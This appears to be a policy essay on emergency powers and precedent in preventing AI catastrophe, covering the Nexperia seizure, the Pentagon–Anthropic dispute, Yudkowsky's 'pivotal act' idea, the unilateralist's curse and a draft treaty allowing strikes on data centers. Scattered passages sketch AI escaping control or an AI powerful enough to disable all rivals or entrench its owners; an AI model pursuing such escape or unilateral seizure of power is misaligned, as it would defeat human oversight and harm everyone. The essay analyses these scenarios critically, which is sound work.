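Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet theory in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They think governments tighten their control when danger rises and relax it when danger falls. For example, Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court during the Civil War, but it came back afterwards. Congress passed a harsh Sedition Act in 1918 and repealed it within three years. If every crisis had permanently reduced Americans' freedom, they should have much less of it now than in 1800. Posner and Vermeule also object that believers in the ratchet don't explain why government powers would only grow, when voters, legislators and judges can all push back.

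The two sides are partly measuring different things. Posner and Vermeule mostly ask whether people got their liberties back, while Higgs asks what authority the government kept. Seizing computing power would be an economic control, so Higgs's evidence applies more directly. But the government has usually given back what it physically took. It returned the railroads in March 1920, after running them since December 1917, and it returned the dozens of plants it seized during the Second World War. The legal authority has lasted longer: the Defense Production Act remained in force long after the war that prompted it because Congress repeatedly extended it.

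A British case fits both theories, because officials found a new use for an emergency power but the government later gave it up. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure. In December 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his to a policeman. The judges upheld his conviction but criticized the police for using a wartime security law for other purposes. The government abolished the cards in 1952, nearly seven years after the war ended.

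Jackson concluded from the experience of Germany, France and Britain that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. Weimar Germany's president could suspend basic rights on his own authority, and German governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that lasted for the rest of his rule. In France, only parliament could grant emergency powers, and it could end them. In Britain, Parliament delegated them to ministers whom it could dismiss. Jackson also suspected that the framers of the American Constitution had left such powers out because they "would tend to kindle emergencies". Three countries are weak evidence, and Weimar's economic collapse and armed political parties would have strained any constitution.

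### Nexperia

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act to take partial control of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister had used the Act since it came into force in 1952. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year. The minister could block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

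China responded within days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries ran low on chips, and AP (2025) reported that Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico. On November 19, after talks with Beijing, Karremans suspended the order as a "show of goodwill". According to European Interest's *Dutch government suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*, China's commerce ministry welcomed this as a first step but complained about a separate Dutch court ruling that had suspended the chief executive.

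The Act had gone unused for 73 years, so this case hardly shows that the government habitually relies on emergency powers. But the government could still use it for a purpose that few people could have had in mind in 1952. The main immediate result was a shortage, even though the Act was meant to keep goods available.

Chinese retaliation ended the order seven weeks into its one-year term. A foreign owner's home country can therefore restrain a seizure, and the difference between a domestic measure and an act against another state begins to disappear. American companies keep many of their AI chips in other countries. If Washington seized Chinese-owned servers to prevent an AI disaster, a Gulf state could more easily justify taking American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* reported a warning that Karremans could use the powers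 again if supplies faltered.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Its aim was a military AI with fewer restrictions rather than AI safety, but a government worried about safety might use the same power.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days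 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

It is unclear whether the Act would have allowed this. Rozenshtein thinks it depends on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. If it only wanted Claude on different terms, the Act's broad language about allocation arguably favored the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards, that would be much more like demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorize. But a credible threat from Hegseth might have been enough to make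 the company give in, even if the government would have lost in court.

An earlier AI safety measure had already made the threat a little stronger. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Republicans called the order overreach, and Trump later rescinded it. Rozenshtein observes that it still made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act didn't reach AI at all. A mild safety measure thus lent legal support to a harsher demand with a different purpose. The effect was probably small, since Hegseth would very likely have made the threat anyway, and a military supplier could hardly claim that a law on defense production had nothing to do with it.

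Anthropic did not give in, and on February 27 the government blacklisted it instead of invoking the Act. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) warned of "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

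Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On August 27 the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process, and wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check". But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a second statute, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a senior official said afterwards that the label still stood. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

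The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every advanced AI model is unpredictable to some degree, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other. An official could therefore use the same argument against any AI company he distrusted, whether he feared a rogue AI or disliked the company's politics. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

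### When the government says everyone could die

Suppose a president took over the country's largest data centers because officials believed that an AI in one of them would soon escape control. In most respects this would be a safer precedent than bombing a data center abroad. Nobody has to die, a judge can order the property returned, and if the owners are American, no nuclear power has a reason to retaliate. Each later abuse of the precedent would usually do less harm than a war.

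Seizing computing power gives it to the government, whereas bombing destroys it. Truman gained little from seizing the steel mills except steel. A government that controlled the most capable AI systems could use them to watch its own citizens, which is one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow. It would also have strong reasons to keep the systems after the danger had passed.

Courts may offer less protection when the claimed danger is extinction. In *Youngstown* the government predicted a national catastrophe, but the Court didn't have to assess that prediction, only whether Congress had authorized the seizure. If officials did have a vaguely worded statute, judges would have to decide whether the danger justified using it, and few judges would want to be wrong about that. The Washington appeals court was already reluctant to intervene over much lower stakes when it refused in April to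 suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between harm to "a single private company" and judicial interference in military technology during a war.

Judges can still ask whether officials considered less intrusive measures without deciding how dangerous an AI is. The statute in the California case required the Pentagon to find that no such measure was reasonably available, and the judge found no record of what other measures it had considered. In an AI emergency, officials would have to explain why they needed the chips themselves rather than a less intrusive measure. Anthropic has reported that the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is a severe step but doesn't involve seizing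 a data center.

Delay in the courts is harder to overcome. A trial judge ruled for the steel companies after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day, and the government held the mills for a total of eight weeks before returning them in working order. If officials seized computing power and erased a model or shredded the chips during a similar delay, the owner could win only money.

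The owner might not get compensation either. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed American companies' oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), decided six months after *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the terminals. A government that called advanced chips a threat to everyone's life could argue that it was removing a hazard rather than taking property for its own use. If it sincerely believed the chips were such a threat, it would act however much compensation it owed.

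An expiry date might not end such an order. The emergencies that best support Posner and Vermeule were mostly wars, which end, whereas the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI would remain. As developers learned to do more with fewer chips, an order that first covered a few giant data centers would have to reach smaller and smaller ones. At each renewal, officials could truthfully say that the danger had not gone away. American law already ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one that Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

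## Does the threat of extinction outweigh the cost of a precedent?

Supporters of a pivotal act hope to permanently stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, whereas officials might have to renew an emergency order indefinitely. This gives supporters a strong answer to the worry about precedent. If the alternative is extinction, no later misuse of the precedent can be as bad, because even a terrible war leaves survivors who can repair their institutions. And if the act succeeds, it ends the race to build dangerous AI, so no later government can use it to justify attacking a competitor in that race.

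That last claim holds only if the action succeeds. In the earlier example, the raid on the data center had a 40% chance of stopping the disaster. Even if success left nobody to imitate the raid, 60% of the expected harm from the precedent would remain. After a failed attempt, the race would continue, and everyone in it would have just seen one competitor attack another.

Extinction also may not be the worst outcome. An AI that could shut down every other developer could probably also keep its owners in power permanently, and some people would consider an endless worldwide tyranny as bad as extinction, or worse. The earlier model of precedents measures harm only in deaths, so it can't settle whether they are right.

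### "Burn all GPUs"

The idea of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was writing about such acts by the mid-2010s. The best-known statement of the argument is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He expected that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the disaster until weaker ones caught up. Building a safe but weak AI wouldn't help, since somebody else would build a stronger one. He concluded that whoever first controlled a powerful AI would have to use it for one very large task that stopped the other developers.

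Yudkowsky's usual example was "burn all GPUs" (other writers often say "melt"), in which microscopic machines would find and destroy the graphics processors that developers around the world use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and had chosen it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need. He thought every real candidate was far outside respectable opinion, so he wanted an example he could honestly disown. He also denied that there were any weak pivotal acts, arguing that an AI strong enough to stop every other developer would be strong enough to kill everyone if its makers had got it wrong.

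Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that could do such a task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That sounds monstrous unless one shares his belief that everyone will almost certainly die otherwise.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argues that people have stretched the term to cover anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. If such a delay isn't enough, bombing one Chinese data center is not a pivotal act, so someone who defends the raid can't claim that it would prevent a later race.

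By 2026 Yudkowsky was arguing publicly against unlawful force. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) responded to an attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to critics who said that anyone who really expected extinction ought to favor violence. He replied that attacking one company would not prevent extinction, however certain someone is that it is coming. Other companies would buy the chips, and other researchers would make the next discovery. He compared such violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. In the earlier model, on his view p is zero, so p × H is zero however large H is.

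Yudkowsky doesn't mention pivotal acts in that essay, and the objection that other developers would carry on doesn't apply to an act that stops all of them. But he writes that only force with "the shape of law" can solve the problem, which is hard to reconcile with a company melting other people's chips. He may have changed his mind about pivotal acts, or he may no longer expect anyone to be able to carry one out safely.

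### The cost of planning one

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected that pivotal acts do harm before anyone performs them. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) describes his meeting at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first lab to build a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others, perhaps by hacking them to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or threatening them until they gave up.

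A laboratory with this plan would have to hire people who could tolerate an adversarial attitude toward the rest of the world. Critch predicted that other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and that as it grew, its staff would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. If the laboratory obtained a powerful AI, the staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Employees would also leave and tell rival laboratories about the plan. The rivals would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks, which could make a disaster more likely even if the laboratory never carried out its plan.

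Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that some unsafe project probably would cause it if the world let every project continue. But he denied that the first successful laboratory must therefore stop the others by itself. He argued that the laboratory would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch even wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he didn't want AI laboratories to plan to build them.

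John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. He argued that the choice should depend on which gave humanity a better chance of survival, aiming for a unilateral act or trying to get the major governments to act jointly. Wentworth thought aiming for a unilateral act improved the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how rivals would react.

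Wentworth's main evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Everyone understands what a plague is, the research involves much less money than AI, and its dangers had been demonstrated many times in frightening ways, yet governments had not banned it worldwide. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the years of preparation it would require.

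Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose cooperation between governments has a 20% chance of preventing extinction if nobody plans a pivotal act. Planning one adds a 10% chance that the act will succeed, but frightens governments so much that cooperation's chance falls to 5%. The total chance of survival is then at most 15%, so the plan makes survival less likely. If cooperation never had more than a 1% chance, the plan clearly makes survival more likely.

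Wentworth was right that a list of costs can't settle this. But his claim that acting alone is at least a hundred times likelier to succeed than cooperation implies that cooperation has at most a 1% chance, since no probability can exceed 100%. The history of arms control makes that look too low. Yudkowsky himself now points out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons much more than many people in the 1940s and 1950s expected, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this despite hating each other. But neither country had to give up its own weapons, whereas an effective halt to AI would bind the leaders in AI too.

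Another participant in the 2022 discussion suggested a compromise: nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that found itself able to carry one out should do so. This would avoid the problems of building an organization around the plan. But if everybody knew that well-meaning teams followed this norm, rivals would still have reason to fear whichever team was in the lead.

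### A process instead of an act

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published in June 2022, Critch proposed "pivotal processes" as an alternative, in which several governments and companies would each make part of the change that a pivotal act was supposed to make all at once. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if states and companies separately designed the emitters and installed them in their own jurisdictions. Critch argued that attempting the process would be safer and more practical than attempting the act, though he didn't predict that it would succeed.

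Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had used the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these measures were. His challenge was fair because a process involving many countries can still include coercion, and a vague description hides it. But such a process still differs greatly from unilateral action in its effect on restraining norms. A government that installs an emitter on its own territory under its own laws breaks no rule protecting other states, so the problem of violating those rules would arise only with countries that refused.

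In the comments on Critch's post, another participant distinguished two meanings of "safer". A cautious laboratory is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely overall if its caution lets a reckless rival finish first. The participant compared this to American regulators who blocked coronavirus tests early in the pandemic. They prevented any harm faulty tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. By the same reasoning, avoiding personal responsibility for breaking a norm is worth little if everyone dies.

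### What happens after the chips melt

Suppose a company melted every advanced chip in the world in one night. Another critic in the 2022 discussion objected that every government would then regard the company as an enemy, and would destroy it if it couldn't defend itself. Governments would also rebuild the chip factories, and after a few years the race would resume in a world that was angrier and less willing to cooperate.

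To prevent this, the company would have to either keep destroying new chips while withstanding the world's armed forces, or persuade governments to go along. The critic concluded that any genuine pivotal act would turn the company into something like a world government. Building an AI that could do all that safely might be no easier than building a fully trustworthy superintelligence, but pivotal acts originally appealed to people because they were supposed to require less.

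One reply was that melting the chips once would not count as a pivotal act unless something also prevented new ones. An AI might do this by winning governments over with propaganda, or by leaving behind tiny machines that destroyed GPUs and were very hard to eradicate. The critic expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a post from August 2023, also notes that an aligned AI might have to keep destroying suitable hardware indefinitely. It adds that the idea of a pivotal act had by then gone thoroughly out of fashion, and that no leading lab seemed to be planning one.

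Even a drastic act that stops the AI race could set a harmful precedent. If the act happens only once, the race starts again, and its participants have a new precedent for drastic unilateral action. If the act's effect lasts, there may be no race, but only because one group can permanently overrule every government. That group would not need to cite the precedent, because it would still have the power to repeat the act.

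### The model with extinction at stake

In the earlier model, the hypothetical raid caused 80,000 expected deaths, 20,000 directly and 60,000 through an average of 0.6 copycat attacks. To offset those deaths, it needed at least an 8% chance (p) of averting a disaster that would kill a million people (H).

If the disaster would instead kill all 8 billion people alive, the required chance is 80,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 0.001%. The precedent still quadruples the required chance, but nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately enough for a fourfold difference to matter.

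The comparison understates the harm from the precedent, however, because it raises the harm from the disaster but not the harm from later attacks. Attacks on AI projects could involve nuclear powers. If each later attack had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, its expected death toll would rise by 10 million. The 0.6 extra attacks would then kill 6.06 million people on average, and the required chance would rise to about 0.076%.

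| Assumptions | Expected deaths from acting | Required chance of averting the disaster (p) |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster would kill 1 million people | 80,000 | 8% |
| The disaster would kill 8 billion people | 80,000 | 0.001% |
| It would kill 8 billion, and each copied act has a 1% chance of a war that kills a billion | 6.08 million | 0.076% |
| It would kill 8 billion, and the first act has that chance too | 16.08 million | 0.2% |
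| It would kill 8 billion, and every act, first or copied, has a 1% chance of causing extinction | 128 million | 1.6% |

All of these thresholds except the first are far below the 8% chance of success in the earlier example. Someone who believed the chance was 8% would act in every case where extinction was at stake, even after making a serious allowance for the harm of setting a precedent. On these numbers, the supporters of drastic action are right that the threat of extinction outweighs the precedent.

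The last row of the table is the only one where the harm on both sides is extinction. Some philosophers would also count all the people who would never be born, which could make H thousands or millions of times larger. That would push the threshold toward zero in the other rows, but in the last row it would stay at about 1.6%, because the harm from the act would grow in proportion to H. The last row is the most relevant to a pivotal act, since by Yudkowsky's account any AI capable of carrying one out could also kill everyone.

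Critch's objection works in the same way. If the plan for a pivotal act made rivals race harder, and this raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, a thousand times the combined loss from the raid and its imitators in the second row. When extinction is at stake, the most important harm from breaking a norm may be that it makes extinction more likely.

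### A reason that anyone can give

A threshold of 0.001% is itself a problem because it lets a government attack if it sees one chance in 100,000 that the attack will save humanity, and hardly any evidence could show that the chance is smaller. A government could use the same reasoning to bomb a foreign virus laboratory or a rival's nuclear missiles. It could even justify bombing an AI safety project by arguing that delay might keep humanity from building the AI that would protect it from a future plague. The government about to be attacked could likewise justify striking first, since the attack might start a nuclear war.

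In 2007 Yudkowsky named a similar puzzle "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands money and threatens to cause an unimaginably large harm if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to show that the victim should pay. Anyone who reasons this way can be manipulated by people who make extreme enough claims.

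Supporters of drastic action can reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities, since most of them think the chance of extinction is large. They could also demand strong evidence before anybody acts. That would be sensible, but the demand would have to come from a general rule, because the calculation itself allows action on very weak evidence. The rule would then be subject to Luban's argument that states should judge a rule by what would happen if most of them followed it.

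A broad reason also raises the expected deaths from the precedent. The earlier example assumed 12 later occasions for a similar wrongful act. If almost every government could use the reason in almost every dispute over dangerous technology, there might be 1,000. The precedent would then lead to 50 extra attacks, each with the same 1% risk of a war that kills a billion people. That would mean 505 million expected deaths, and the required chance of success would rise to 6.3%. Someone who estimated that chance at 8% would still go ahead, but with little margin.

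### The most alarmed actor decides

When several actors can each take a drastic step, the one most convinced of the need for it will act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much action even if everybody means well. Suppose ten actors could each carry out an act that is in fact unnecessary, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it necessary. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them acts.

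In the general version of the model, each actor's estimate of the act's value is the true value, V, plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead by mistake is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

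The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat once acted on a fear similar to the one that drives the AI debate. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When the war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on an atomic bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

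Precedents make the unilateralist's curse worse. If an earlier act raised each of the ten actors' chance of wrongly judging another act necessary from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of them acted would rise from 40% to 65%. The risk also depends on the number of actors. Perhaps only three could ever attempt a pivotal act, which would make the chance of a mistake 14% at the original 5% each. If 50 groups could sabotage a data center by hacking, it would be 92%.

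An actor can correct for the curse by counting it as evidence against acting when others have considered the same question and held back. Suppose each actor also recognizes a real need 80% of the time. One judgment that the act is necessary should multiply the odds that it really is by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. One judgment that it isn't should multiply them by 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Two contrary judgments are therefore enough to cancel a favorable one. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a simpler remedy, in which people keep their own opinions but defer to existing laws or a majority vote when they act. The ban on force already works somewhat like this, because under it a government may not attack, however sure it is that an attack would help.

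These figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. People who take pivotal acts seriously often read the same essays and know each other, so their errors are probably correlated. If all ten relied on a single argument that had a 5% chance of misleading them, the chance of a wrongful act would be 5%, not 40%. But they would all be wrong together, and could take their agreement as confirmation. The same goes for opponents. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that if most people get their opinion from one authority, their agreement is worth little more than that authority's opinion.

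The post argues that lone actors have mostly done good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Neither Tubman's case nor Petrov's strongly supports a pivotal act. Tubman did not put the whole world at risk, and Petrov prevented an attack that would have been based on a mistaken estimate.

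Armstrong (2016) makes a more practical objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, which is that institutions usually contain the problem. A city could probably afford to cool the planet by releasing sulfates into the upper atmosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over everyone else's objections. Armstrong thinks this protection fails for new technologies, weakly regulated fields and rare catastrophes, where estimates differ widely because there is little data. He says future AI involves all three.

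The curse also applies to people who refuse to act. Bostrom and colleagues show that if any one member of a group can block a decision, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. Their example is the veto in the UN Security Council. If each of the five permanent members had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a necessary measure, at least one of them would block it 23% of the time. Someone who opposes unilateral action because of the curse should therefore also be uneasy about letting one government stop everyone else from acting.

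### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The same arithmetic helps explain why people want a pivotal act. If ten laboratories could each release a superintelligence, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly believing its own was safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one laboratory would release a dangerous one.

Bostrom turned this kind of worry into a general argument in a 2019 essay, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been beneficial and some mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asked readers to imagine that physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and no government could stop them all.

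Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilization, unless civilization has first become much better at prevention. He thought two powers could offer general protection. One was preventive policing so effective that almost nobody could carry out a forbidden act, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. The other was global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He recognized that a despot could abuse both, and he didn't claim to have proved that the world is vulnerable.

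If Bostrom is right, a strict ban on preventive powers could be fatal, and anyone who cares about norms has to explain how the existing ones would protect against a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. But his argument supports lasting institutions much more than a single act. Surveillance and enforcement would have to continue for as long as the technology remained possible, and they would work better if most people accepted them. Whoever carried out a pivotal act would be seizing these powers without anybody's agreement.

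A reader's comment on *AI Regulation May Be More Important* disputes that AI makes the world vulnerable in this way. It argues that a trustworthy AI could protect people from later, dangerous ones without banning them, so no pivotal act would be necessary. The trustworthy AI could expand its industry so far that the others never caught up, find weaknesses in software before attackers did, and block engineered diseases with physical barriers and early detection. But the reader concedes that growth on this scale could let one country safely disarm its rivals, who would have good reason to attack before that happened. Another reader worries that a system able to prevent dangerous AI forever would need to be more stable than any state in history, and that a bad government in control of it might never fall.

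### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of the dispute is about facts. One participant in the comments on Critch's second post traced it to disagreement over how likely disaster is by default and whether the world changes in sudden jumps or many small steps. Someone who expects almost certain death will accept a dangerous gamble that a more hopeful person would refuse. This participant guessed that acts planned as pivotal acts had only a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution. Another thought most of humanity's hope lay in such an act, and compared it to the one key that fits a particular lock. If nothing else would work, it hardly matters whether change is usually gradual.

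Evidence could in principle settle some of this disagreement. A treaty that slowed the leading developers would count heavily against Wentworth's low estimate of the chances of cooperation, and repeated failures to agree on one would support it. Evidence about whether a pivotal act could succeed and last is much harder to get, since nobody can test one on a small scale.

Other disagreements would remain even if both sides accepted the same probabilities. In the 2022 exchange, Wentworth imagined a harmless virus that would spread around the world and make everyone immune to all other viruses. His answer to whether one should release it, if it worked as promised, was "yes, obviously", because official approval would take a decade or more and many people would die in the meantime. Someone who believes that nobody may treat billions of people without their consent would refuse. Someone else might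 accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to avoid living under a power that nobody could remove. No calculation of lives saved would prove either person wrong.

Acting without consent would also provoke resistance, though. Rivals would race against a laboratory that planned to overrule them, and governments would rebuild their chip factories, partly because people resent having such decisions made for them. A supporter of a pivotal act would have to include that resistance when estimating p, even if they gave consent no moral weight.

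## Can a drastic action be made hard for others to exploit?

A drastic action can weaken a norm by starting a new legal rule, giving others an excuse, making governments fear that their rivals will strike, or leaving the actor without standing to object to similar acts. No safeguard proposed so far reliably prevents all four. The most ambitious is to get other states' consent before an emergency comes, since people resist a drastic action partly because nobody asked them. Less ambitious safeguards would make the actor account for its evidence, admit that it broke the law, or pay for the damage.

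### Force that people can see coming

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. In a well-run country, only a few known bodies may use force, and they follow rules that anyone can learn. Someone who pays his taxes knows that the police won't come for him. Even people under an unjust law are safer if they know how to stay out of trouble. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to apply this principle to AI. Governments would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and destroy an illegal data center with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

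His hardest example is North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats say plainly that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. He wants blunt language because he thinks many wars start when someone misreads a conditional threat, and he suggests that Hitler took Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 for weakness. But Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, also assured him that the British were bluffing, so plainer words might not have helped.

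Predictable force would mainly reduce fear. A country without a large stock of AI chips would know it was not a target, and a later attacker could not easily use the same justification without showing that its victim had broken a specific limit. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that Yudkowsky had no good argument for assuming that states use force predictably. The reader argued that states often use violence capriciously, and that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, it was defending norms the king had violated. The reply is fair. A state's surprise raid on a rival's data center would fail Yudkowsky's own test, because the rival could neither predict nor avoid it.

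The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus.

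Under Article XII of the draft, a member state may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is violating the limits to build superintelligence, or imminently intends to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the action to change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

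These terms would do much to protect the ban on force among members. A member that has agreed to the possibility of a strike has much less ground to call one aggression, and the promise not to retaliate makes a strike less likely to start a war. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial model, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But lawyers disagree about whether a government can give up its protection against a future attack that it would oppose when it happened.

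The draft also lets a single member strike without the Council's approval, on evidence that it judges for itself. The Council's later review offers little protection against the two most powerful members, China and the United States, because its decisions require consensus and either country could probably block a finding against itself. Requiring the Council's approval in advance would fix this, but it would also let each of them veto a strike on its own country's projects.

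### States that never signed

Article XII applies to members and non-members alike. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is milder. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and no treaty authorized other states to bomb them when they built nuclear weapons.

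A treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it, and if a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. Suppose India stayed out and trained a large model. A strike on it by the treaty's members would still be unilateral, because India would have accepted neither the limit nor the body enforcing it. India could predict the strike and avoid it by obeying, just as a shopkeeper can avoid a gangster's violence by paying him. Predictability makes force less frightening, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to use it.

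Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defense to justify strikes on outsiders. They write in the draft that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions", although many of the actions it allows would usually be called preventive. If the United States and China signed a text containing that sentence, it would change the law more than a single raid would, since both would be openly endorsing a wider right of self-defense. The draft's notes also show that precedents can be used to support actions with quite different aims. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as support for Protective Actions, though the governments behind those attacks were not trying to regulate AI.

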